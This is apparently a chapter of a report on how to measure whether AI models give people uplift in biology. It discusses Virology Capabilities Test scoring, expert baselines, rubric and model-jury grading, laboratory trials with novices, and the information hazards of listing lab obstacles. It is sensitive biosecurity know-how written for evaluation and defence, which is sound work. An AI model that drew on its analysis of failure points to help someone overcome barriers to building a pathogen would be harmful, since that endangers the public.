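Evaluators usually run the test in a multiple-response format, in which each question has between four and ten statements and the person or model has to pick out the true ones. A harmless version might give the five dye readings, the last three a fifth too low, and then these statements:

1. Measuring the same tubes again will give much the same readings.
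2. Resetting the instrument to zero will correct the last three readings.
3. The mistake happened between the second and third tubes.
4. Wiping the sample containers will correct the last three readings.
5. Remaking only the last tube will correct the whole set.

Statements 1 and 3 are true, and only someone who selects exactly those two gets the mark. The formula in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is:

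Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of true statements in question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracket is 1 if the two sets match and 0 otherwise.

Someone who tosses a coin for each of n statements gets them all right with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is about 6% for four statements, 3% for the five above, and 0.1% for ten. If the test had equal numbers of questions of each length from four to ten statements, a guesser would average 1.8%. A score of 22% is far better than guessing in this format, but it would be worse than guessing on a test with four options and one right answer, where a guesser averages 25%.

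For the baseline, SecureBio gave each expert questions they had not seen before, from the specialities they had named. About three dozen experts took part, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Their average score was 22.1%.

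Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already outscored the median expert in February 2024. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 34 of the 36 experts (94%) on the questions each of them had answered. More recent models score between 50% and just over 60%, including Mythos 5.1 at 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, scored about 54% when run without the software of OpenAI's Codex coding tool, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

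SecureBio has since revised the test. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 107 of them without images, and experts averaged 21.1% on those 107. Reflection, which develops open-weight models that anyone can download, ran 13 such models on the text-only questions. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. A difference of two or three points between a score on this version and one on the original doesn't mean much.

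### Why experts miss questions that other experts wrote

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks such as the VCT are easier to interpret than other biological evaluations, because example questions are usually available. The experts' average score on the VCT is harder to interpret. It doesn't mean that virologists make the wrong decision in the laboratory four times out of five.

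Strict scoring could explain much of the experts' low average. If an expert judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ. With six statements, a score of 22% corresponds to judging 78% of statements correctly, and a model's score of 55% corresponds to 91%. The gap is 33 points when whole questions are scored but only 13 when statements are scored individually. The experts' true accuracy per statement may be lower than 78%, since someone who misunderstands the fault will probably get several statements wrong at once.

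Zhang and colleagues also used edit distance, which gives partial credit by counting the statements that someone would have to add to their answer or remove from it to make it correct. A technician who selects statements 1, 3 and 4 in the dye question has an edit distance of 1, while one who selects 2 and 5 has a distance of 4. Both score zero by exact match, although the first would give much better help.

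The average is also lower because SecureBio removed questions that were easy to look up. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that experts score 60% on the WMDP benchmark, which concentrates on theory. With four options per question, a person who knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. Experts therefore do better on WMDP even after allowing for guessing, but the comparison can't separate the effect of testing practical knowledge from the effect of harder questions and stricter marking.

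Giving experts questions in their own specialities should reduce but not eliminate the effect of narrow experience. Experts report their own specialities, and a virologist can reasonably claim a field after using only some of its methods. Experts may also have learned different habits. A technician whose laboratory never has clean sample containers may think first of wiping them, regardless of the readings.

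The answer key rests on agreement among a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are surprisingly poor at identifying the consensus of their field, while leading models are good at it, perhaps because they learned from the writings of so many specialists. A model would therefore give useful advice where the consensus is right. Where the consensus is wrong, a model gains a mark for repeating the error, and an expert who knows the correct answer loses one. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. These are worth rechecking, but the models' agreement with each other doesn't prove the key wrong, because they may have learned the same mistake.

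The remaining explanation is effort. Zhang and colleagues point out that most of the novices doing their written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results, and so had little reason to cheat. People paid this way also have little reason to work hard on a difficult question, and the same could be true of experts paid a flat fee.

An evaluator can test each explanation separately.

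| Possible reason for a low score | How to check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | Mark the same answers statement by statement | Experts judge most statements correctly but complete few questions |
| Narrow speciality | Record beforehand whether each expert has done the procedure personally | Scores are much higher on procedures they have done |
| Local practice | Ask those who disagree with the key about their equipment and materials | People from similar laboratories give the same "wrong" answer |
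| Disputed answer | Ask the author and the dissenters for evidence, or try the step if it is harmless | The evidence favours the dissenters, or neither side |
| Weak incentives | Offer a bonus for correct answers to half the experts, chosen at random | Those with the bonus take longer and score higher |

Marking by statement takes almost no effort, so it should come first. The pattern of errors can also help distinguish hard questions from faulty keys. Suppose ten technicians take a 20-question test on the dye exercise and nobody matches the key on three questions. If their answers to the first two are scattered, those questions may simply be hard. If seven of the ten give the same answer to the third, the evaluator should suspect the key, or a habit that the question's author doesn't share. A score that is still low after all these checks suggests that the experts don't know the answers.

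### Twelve experts and 52 troubleshooting questions

For TroubleshootingBench, which it introduced in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI instead asked experts to write out unpublished procedures from their own work. The experts then wrote three short-answer questions for each procedure by introducing a mistake into one step and describing what would happen as a result. A question about the dye exercise might describe the five readings and ask which step the student had done badly.

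Experts submitted more than 100 procedures and checked each other's work, after which OpenAI kept 52. It then chose one question from each procedure and gave the 52 questions to 12 other experts with doctorates. Models answer the same questions, and the threshold is the 80th-percentile expert score.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* emphasises physical steps that people rarely write down in detail, and it uses unpublished procedures, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers. But its question writers invented the mistakes in their questions, while the VCT's writers drew on problems from their own work. If a writer has never made a particular mistake, the answer key can only be a prediction of its result.

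A baseline from 12 people is also imprecise. The 80th percentile falls at roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two strong experts could move the threshold by several points. Individual scores are uncertain too. On a set of 52 questions, someone who could answer 40% of all such questions would score between about 33% and 47% about two-thirds of the time. A model that beats the threshold by three points has not clearly done better than the experts. Evaluators should publish the range of the 12 scores along with the threshold.

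### Choosing the bar

A model that scores 70% on OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific's questions beats the individual baseline of 63% but not the consensus baseline of 80%. An evaluator could therefore accurately report either that the model exceeds expert performance or that it falls short.

The phrase "expert baseline" covers several different statistics.

| Test | Baseline | What the figure represents |
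|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Average of individual experts in their own specialities |
| World-Class Biology, on rare specialist knowledge | 14% | Just above the average of biologists with doctorates |
| ProtocolQA, on finding mistakes in procedures | 54% | Expert at the 80th percentile |
| OpenAI and Gryphon's questions | 63% | Expert at the 80th percentile |
| OpenAI and Gryphon's questions | 80% | Most common expert answer to each question |

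A consensus baseline depends on panel size. Suppose that every technician on a panel answers 60% of questions about the dye exercise correctly and that their errors are independent. A majority of five technicians will be right on 68% of the questions, and a majority of 11 will be right on 75%. The larger panel sets a higher bar, even though its individual members know no more. Shared training would reduce the gain. An evaluator who reports a consensus score should therefore say how many people contributed and whether they answered separately.

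Both bars are only indirect evidence of uplift, and which is more relevant depends on the threat model. The individual baseline shows whether the model answers questions as well as a specialist, which matters for someone who can't consult one. For a team that already includes specialists, whether the model beats one of them matters less than whether it knows things that none of them knows.

The two totals aren't enough to work out how much the model would add to such a team. For example, a specialist might answer 63% of the questions correctly and a model 70%. If the model is right on every question that the specialist gets right, it can add only 7 points. If their errors are independent, at least one of them will be right on 89% of the questions (1 − 0.37 × 0.30), a possible gain of 26 points. The team would get the whole gain only if it could always tell which answer was right. An evaluator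 needs the answers to each question to find out which case is closer to the truth, and these are worth keeping even when only the totals are safe to publish.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference directly for novices, who averaged 5% on the VCT with the internet alone and 28% with AI models. The experts averaged 22%, but the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, at least three times as long as the experts. These results show uplift in answering written questions, which experts had already put into technical language. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) warns that people often treat scores on such questions as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices.

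An individual baseline is a more cautious trigger for further testing than a group baseline, because a model will normally reach it first. But it is no longer much use for comparing the newest models. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests SecureBio ran. Group baselines can extend the scale, and in March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant to measure how well experts do on the VCT as a group. However, o3 had matched a top team of virologists by that April, so a group baseline is unlikely to separate the newest models either.

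Evaluators should set the threshold for expert-level performance before they see the model's score. Otherwise, a developer whose model scores 70% could set the threshold at 80% and report that the model remains below expert level.

### Marking open answers

An expert who marks a long answer without a rubric will reward whatever they consider important. A rubric makes the criteria explicit, but every person and model still has to receive the same task. In one part of a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a required item out of the instructions for human participants. Three of the rubric's ten criteria depended on that item, so the team marked people on the other seven and models on all ten. A person who met five criteria would score 71%, while a model that met the same five plus one of the other three would score only 60%. Zhang and colleagues disclose the mismatch and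 say a strict comparison would require marking the models again.

Graders should not know whether an answer came from an expert, a novice or a model, since someone who expects models to make things up may look harder for errors in their answers. Removing names may not be enough to hide the source. In the same study, people with access to models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. An evaluator can put every answer into a common format before grading, then test the blinding by asking graders to guess where each one came from.

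Blind comparison is an alternative to awarding points. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, industry experts compare a model's work with a human's and judge it better, as good, or worse, according to The Decoder. Many people find this easier than choosing a mark out of ten. However, the result is only relative, so if two plans for the dye exercise both omit mixing, a grader can say which is better written without noticing that neither will work.

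Two experts should mark at least a sample of the answers independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when most answers pass or most fail. Suppose two technicians mark 100 answers to the dye question. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails. They agree on 80%, but each passes 80 answers overall, so they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

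κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A score this low is reason for the evaluator to discuss the 20 disputed answers with both technicians and rewrite the criterion that caused most of the disputes. As with interview ratings, a compromise mark would hide the reasons for the disagreement.

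Experts are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of answers, so developers often have another model mark them using the rubric. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes automated graders for short and long answers. An expert can check such a grader by marking a random sample without seeing the automated marks. Suppose the expert passes 50 of 100 answers, and the automated grader passes 45 of those 50 along with 15 that the expert failed. The two agree on 80% of the answers, but the automated grader raises the score from 50% to 60%. If it raises every model's score equally, their ranking won't change, but a comparison with a human baseline that experts marked will be skewed in the models' favor.

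The sample should include answers from every model, because an automated grader may favour a particular style. For World-Class Biology, a set of open questions about research, Reflection used a jury of three models that decided by majority vote. All three were also among the 13 models being compared, so each helped mark its own answers. Reference explanations and expert rubrics limited the potential bias, as did the fact that two jurors could outvote the third. An expert could measure any remaining bias by marking a sample of the three jurors' answers and checking whether the jury graded them more leniently than those of the other ten models.

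### Grading a plan that nobody carries out

Reflection also ran a small trial with people before it released Beam in November 2026. It recruited 20 participants from outside science and engineering, none educated beyond undergraduate level. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, without knowing which they had. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with the model as their only source of information, and did no laboratory work.

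Nemesys Insights, one of the firms behind the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, developed the rubric with its own specialists and two outside experts. It lists 14 indicators that a workable plan should contain, each with pass/fail criteria and a weight for its importance. The team left out several key indicators so that the rubric would not itself become a guide. The indicators make up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depends on how far through the sequence of stages the plan gets before it fails. One expert graded all the plans.

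Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the group's average would have been 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, but also describes it as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to which participants happened to get which model.

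Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores are consistent with this, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift from either model. It was better suited to Reflection's narrower question of whether Beam would add to the risk from models that people can already download. The many zeros also make the rubric poor at distinguishing between beginners, because a participant who almost met several criteria gets the same score as one who wrote nothing useful. Adding a few easier indicators to the rubric would separate them.

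Having a second expert grade the 20 plans would have been inexpensive. Simple agreement would probably be high because most plans scored zero, so the useful check would be whether both experts gave points to the same three plans and scored the best one at about 56.

A weighted sum can also understate how serious an early mistake is, because it gives credit for later steps that the mistake has made worthless. Under a rubric with five equally important stages and the same 80/20 split, a written plan of the dye exercise that is wrong only at the last stage, the calculation, scores 80. A plan that is wrong only at the second stage, the dilutions, scores 68, because it earns four-fifths of the indicator points but gets only one-fifth of the way through the sequence. At the bench, the student with the wrong calculation could correct it in five minutes, while the student with the wrong dilutions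 would have spoiled every later sample and might not realise it, yet their scores differ by only 12 points.

An expert with a rubric can judge whether a plan includes the right steps in the right order, with sensible quantities. But they can't tell from the plan whether the writer could carry out the steps, obtain the equipment, or notice and fix a failure. Reflection lists these among the things its trial did not capture. A plan for the dye exercise that says "mix each tube thoroughly" would earn full marks for mixing even if the writer believes one swirl is enough.

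## Checking expert claims against trials with people

Trials with people measure how well participants do the work, which graders can't judge from a written plan. Trials can also test experts' claims about the work, if someone first states them in a form that the results could contradict.

### Turning a claim into a prediction

The technician thinks that beginners who get low readings will measure the same tubes again and believe the result. Almost any trial outcome would fit a claim that loose, so the evaluator can ask how many of 40 chemistry graduates, each given a badly mixed second tube, will hand in the low readings. Suppose the technician says 24. If 30 hand them in, the trial supports the claim. If only 8 do, the obstacle is much smaller than the technician thought. A result of 20 would be weak evidence either way, because chance alone can easily change a count like this by three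 or four.

Claims about causes need a different design. One expert may say that beginners spoil the dilutions because they lack hands-on skill, and another that their instructions leave things out. Both expect many failures, so counting failures can't show which expert is right. They disagree about how well beginners would do with perfect instructions. The evaluator can test this by adding a third group to the usual two and giving it instructions that experts have written and checked.

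Suppose 60 of 100 students succeed with the internet alone. If 90 of 100 succeed with the checked instructions, most of the failures came from missing information. If only 63 do, improving the written advice would achieve little, and a model would have to help in some other way, such as spotting mistakes as students work. If 90 succeed with the checked instructions but only 65 with a model, the problem is the model's advice or the way students used it.

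### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial whose results superforecasters and virologists tried to predict. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2025. It had only two groups, but it is the largest hands-on test so far. They recruited 153 novices, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many had some book knowledge.

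The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use it along with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without their safety classifiers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no procedures, and they could not ask anyone for technical help or study at home. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

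The trial had five tasks, all with low-risk materials. Three formed a core series that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was the share of people who completed all three. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

The team recorded its expectations when it calculated how many people to recruit. The table compares them with the trial's results. The rates for single tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

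| Task | Expected, internet | Expected, with models | Actual, internet | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

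The expectations were nearly right for growing cells and badly wrong for the other two core tasks. The success rate for growing cells without models was 55%, close to the planning figure of 53%, yet the paper describes it as much higher than anticipated. The surprise makes more sense in comparison with the common view that people learn this work from a mentor, since nobody taught these participants anything beyond safety and the use of AI models.

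The outside forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed also expected too much, though their median forecasts were closer to the results than the team's own figures. Recording both sets of forecasts in advance made it much harder for anyone to claim afterwards that they had expected the results.

The main result is imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. The ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with the models greatly reducing success as with them greatly increasing it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

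The team combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect was positive. The upper limit is the most useful result because it makes a fivefold average effect very unlikely for people like these using models from mid-2025, although it sets no limit on what the most skilful user could gain. The team designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned beforehand.

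The people with models also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the paper tracks, all except the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at all the earlier ones.

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and among the 128 people who attended regularly, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. That comparison excludes people who dropped out, possibly for different reasons in each group, and the team did not adjust for testing several tasks. A developer would be unwise to base a threshold on it.

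 A developer should treat it as a lead for the next trial.

The results also support the warning against multiplying success rates. Producing the virus required success at growing cells, so anyone who managed the two core tasks other than growing cells had completed the sequence. In the internet group, 18% managed one of these two tasks and 12% managed the other. If success at the two tasks were independent, about 2% of the group, or fewer than two people, would have managed both. Five did, which suggests that the same capable people tended to succeed at each.

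The warm-up was close to the dye exercise. Participants made 15 dilutions of a food dye, and staff measured how much light each absorbed. Every dilution had to be within 5% of its target. Few people managed this at first, so the team set an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks. About four-fifths eventually met the original standard. Half of the AI group met it within about two days, and half of the internet group within about three. Those who succeeded typically needed five attempts with models and eight without.

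This result supports Jia, Bostock and Mak's view that people can learn manual technique quickly, and the learning was faster than the weeks they allow for unsupervised learning. It is also consistent with Olvera's report that students can need more than fifty attempts to pipette properly, because eight attempts at 15 dilutions make 120 dilutions.

Participants found the models less useful than outsiders expected. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Participants who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing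 cells. Prior biology experience was not associated with success, but nearly everyone had so little of it that the trial could hardly have detected an effect.

### Whether hands or advice failed

The DNA task began with a planning step at a computer, where participants had to work out which of the supplied components to use and how to join them before going to the bench. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right components, yet only 12 completed the task. It looked as though most had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

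Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The recount is based on what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
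| Had the right components | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a workable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 went to the bench with a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but did not succeed. By the original count, 44 people seemed to have failed despite good preparation. The recount reduces that to 17, so bad plans contributed at least as much to the failures as a lack of practical skill, which had seemed to be the main cause. The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice on planning, which requires no hands-on work.

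Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say only, with good reason, that the success rate at the bench could be as high as this. The people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench, so the other 31 might have done worse even with the same plan. Relying on the last attempt could also raise the figure, because someone who had the right plan, failed through clumsiness and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure and be left out of the 29. With so few people, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 26% to 59%.

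The figure still helps set limits on the effect of better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12, a success rate of 32% compared with 18% in the internet group. If the extra workable plans had all gone to people who would have failed at the bench anyway, the AI group would still have had 12 successes. Better advice could therefore have made a large difference to this task or none. A third group given checked instructions would have narrowed that range.

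To conclude that the models held people back, an evaluator would also have to compare the AI group's recount with the same recount for the internet group, whose members had to make the same plan without a model. If the internet group's plans were just as bad, the models failed to help but didn't hold people back.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly worded requests better. A repeat of the trial is therefore more likely to show a larger effect, but we can't infer how large, because some people would still ignore good advice or carry it out badly.

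### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

A much smaller trial gave a result more favorable to the model. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used only the internet, and five used the internet and OpenAI's o1. Each attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

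If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about a quarter of the time. An expert also helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups and makes the success rates a poor guide to what people can do alone. The totals after a second attempt need correcting before reuse, because the paper gives three successes out of five for the internet group but describes only two, one on each attempt.

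The pilot's observations are more valuable than its totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice repeatedly directed volunteers to press a red button on instruments that had none. Volunteers found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. The model in the main pilot gave better guidance, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed the work. A written test would not reveal these problems because no one uses the instruments during it.

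Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on describing how people succeed or fail, and that formal significance tests make little sense when participants vary so much. The larger trial gives them some support, because its notebooks and transcripts explained more than its main test did. But description can't show how often the same person would have succeeded without the model, so studies still need a comparison group.

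They also recommend tasks that very few people can finish without a model, since there is no room for uplift if most of the comparison group succeeds. But some people must be able to finish the tasks with a model, and in the larger trial hardly anyone finished the core sequence with or without one. Their advice to divide the work into independent segments is a good remedy. If everyone who spoils the dye dilutions receives a correct set before taking readings, the evaluator learns about both steps from every student.

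### Why a written trial found a much larger effect

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, all done on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

The ratio of 4.16 sounds less dramatic beside the underlying scores. A commentary on the study, *Novice Uplift?*, gives them as 5% without models and 17% with them, a rise of 12 points that still left most answers wrong. Dividing those scores gives only 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a calculation that allows for differences between questions or people.

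Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the study's short written questions, working with and without models on successive tasks. Another 47, with a scientific or technical background and programming experience, did the long computing tasks, usually one each. The written results therefore come from many answers by few people, some of whom had tested models before. A trial with ten other people might have produced a noticeably different ratio.

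Still, the gap between a fourfold effect on paper and an uncertain 1.4-fold effect in the laboratory is large. Differences between the models can't explain much of this gap, because both trials offered models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The choice of questions is part of the explanation. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out anything that is easy to look up, so a group with only the internet was bound to score badly on it. The laboratory tasks had no such filter. They were standard procedures, and anyone could find videos of people doing similar work, so the internet was a better alternative to an AI model for these tasks than for the test.

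The trials also counted success differently from written tests. A written test scores each answer separately, so one wrong answer doesn't affect the next. In the laboratory, a person had to complete three long tasks, and a mistake at any point could undo weeks of progress. A novice there also has to notice and describe the problem, which is already described in a written question.

In the written study, models working alone often beat novices who were using models, so people lost some of the benefit even without any physical work. The recount of the DNA task showed the same kind of loss in the laboratory trial. Part of the gap between the two trials therefore comes from the difficulty of asking a good question and recognising a bad answer, rather than from tacit knowledge. That difficulty may shrink as models improve and people get used to them.

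### Novices or trained people

Nearly all of this evidence concerns beginners. Researchers disagree about whether they are the right people to test.

One reason to test novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. If the ratio is a thousand to one, and members of both groups are equally likely to want to cause mass harm, biologists are the greater danger only if they are more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. A model that makes success possible for novices would also change the situation more than one that saves a specialist some time. Finally, novices are easier to study, because an evaluator can recruit 150 of them, randomly assign them to two groups and expect the groups to be similar.

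Those who favour trained participants reply that a test of novices detects the risk too late. A trained person knows what to ask, can tell when an answer is wrong and already has the basic manual skills, so they can use a better model as soon as it appears. By the time novices begin to complete the work, people with some training may have been benefiting for a year or more. Some past attackers also had scientific training. On this view, the important participants are people who can do most of the work but lack one or two pieces of knowledge.

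The available results tend to support the second view, but only for written work. In an early OpenAI study, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of plans by 0.88 points out of ten for people with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic has since run written trials with biologists who hold doctorates. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a trial reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the scores were 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, a ratio of 1.7. Graders did not think even the best plans were fully workable, and since nobody carried the plans out, the trials can't show how many of the faults a biologist would have caught in the lab.

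Nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial with trained biologists. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. A METR staff member who helped run the trial with 153 novices warns that it addressed only one threat model. Teams of experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight.

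Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do. One solution is for each person to do two matched tasks in random order, one with the model and one without. If a technician takes 40 minutes to trace a fault unaided and 30 with a model, that comparison is useful even if a professor takes 90 and 70. However, people who use the model first may apply what they learned from it to the unaided task, which would make the model look less helpful than it is.

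The choice of participants should depend on the threshold being tested. A trial with novices provides evidence about whether a model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but almost none about CB-2, which concerns replacing rare specialists. If there is money for only one trial, recruiting people with some relevant training is a sensible compromise, because they can attempt more of the steps than novices can.

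### Keeping up with new models

By November 2026, no hands-on trial of models released that year had been published. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median estimate that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They had not seen the recount of the planning errors, which might have raised their estimates.

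Four leading models came out while the 2025 trial was running, according to METR, and developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Developers would keep using those tests for each release, and tighten a model's safeguards if the next trial's results were alarming. This works only if a release is reversible, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

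The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two sets of biology questions, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). The trial also took four people more than a year, and METR considers skilled staff scarcer than money. METR adds that developers should build their safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop.

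METR also cautions that trials may underestimate what a model makes possible, since participants are slow to learn how to use it and other companies may later build better tools around it. Trials can also overestimate it. The 2025 trial supplied the laboratory, the materials and a safe place to work, which a real attacker would have to arrange.

### Revising the list of obstacles

After a trial, the evaluator compares each obstacle that practitioners predicted with what happened. The most important preparation is to record where each participant stopped and what they were trying to do at the time. The notebooks from the DNA task were essential for this, because participants' requests for materials turned out to be a poor record of their plans. Two people who don't know which group each participant was in can then sort the participants who failed into those who never started, those with an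 unworkable plan, and those with a sound plan.

| Result for a step in the dye exercise | Revision |
|---|---|
| Most students pass with the internet alone | Remove the obstacle or lower its rating |
| Most fail with the internet but pass with checked instructions | Record it as missing information, which a better model could supply |
| Most fail even with checked instructions | Keep it, and find out whether the cause is manual skill, attention or time |
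| The model gave wrong advice | Mark the obstacle as temporary and repeat the question with each new model |
| The model gave good advice that students did not follow | Find out whether they misunderstood it, distrusted it or could not carry it out |
| Hardly anyone reached the step | Leave the rating unchanged and mark it as untested |
| Students failed at a step that nobody had listed | Add it, and ask practitioners why they left it out |

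The evaluator should then show the results to the experts who made the predictions. An expert who expected 24 of 40 graduates to hand in the low readings, when only 8 did, may have a good explanation. For example, the trial's instrument may display a warning that most others lack. The evaluator can treat that explanation as a new prediction and test it with an instrument that gives no warning. Until then, the evaluator should give the original claim less weight.

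Each revised entry needs a date, the name of the model and a description of the participants. "Beginners can't plan this step, even with AI" may have been a fair summary of the DNA task in 2025, but it could be wrong for a model released a year later. If a model scores well on a written question about mixing but its users still fail to mix their tubes, the evaluator should keep the question as a test of the model's advice and stop treating it as evidence of what users can do.

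A null result, meaning no clear difference between the groups, is evidence that the model has no effect only if the trial could have detected one. It also doesn't show that manual skill is the obstacle, since bad advice, poor questions or lack of time would produce the same result. If only 2 of 50 students in each group finish the dye exercise because nearly everyone spoils the dilutions, the trial provides almost no information about the readings or the calculation.

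An evaluator can report the largest effect consistent with the data. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. A gain of more than about 7 points on the core sequence is therefore unlikely for novices with eight weeks, a supplied laboratory and models from mid-2025. A gain of 5 points is still quite possible and would have nearly doubled the number who succeeded.

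## Protecting sensitive knowledge and reporting the method

Interviews about laboratory work can produce a written list of what goes wrong and how to fix it. Much of this knowledge may previously have existed only, as Olvera puts it, "in practitioners' hands and heads". Interviewers can create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information, without anyone intending harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that information, rather than materials, is increasingly the main security concern in biology, and that existing security practices are poorly suited to managing it.

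### Why the list is more dangerous than its parts

Suppose a beginner has to overcome five obstacles in the dye exercise and has a 60% chance of overcoming each one using scattered manuals and videos. The chance of overcoming all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A written remedy that raises the chance for one obstacle to 95% raises the overall chance only to about 12%, so a reviewer who looked at each remedy separately might reasonably approve all five. Together, the five remedies raise the overall chance to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The calculation assumes that the obstacles are independent and that a written remedy is enough, which it often isn't when the obstacle is a lack of physical skill, but it shows why approving findings one at a time is unsafe.

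Someone with the list also learns which problems matter most and, if the coder has done good work, which remedies other practitioners have confirmed. Publishing the list could spoil the test too, because a developer might train a later model on the answers.

### Safeguards for the interviews

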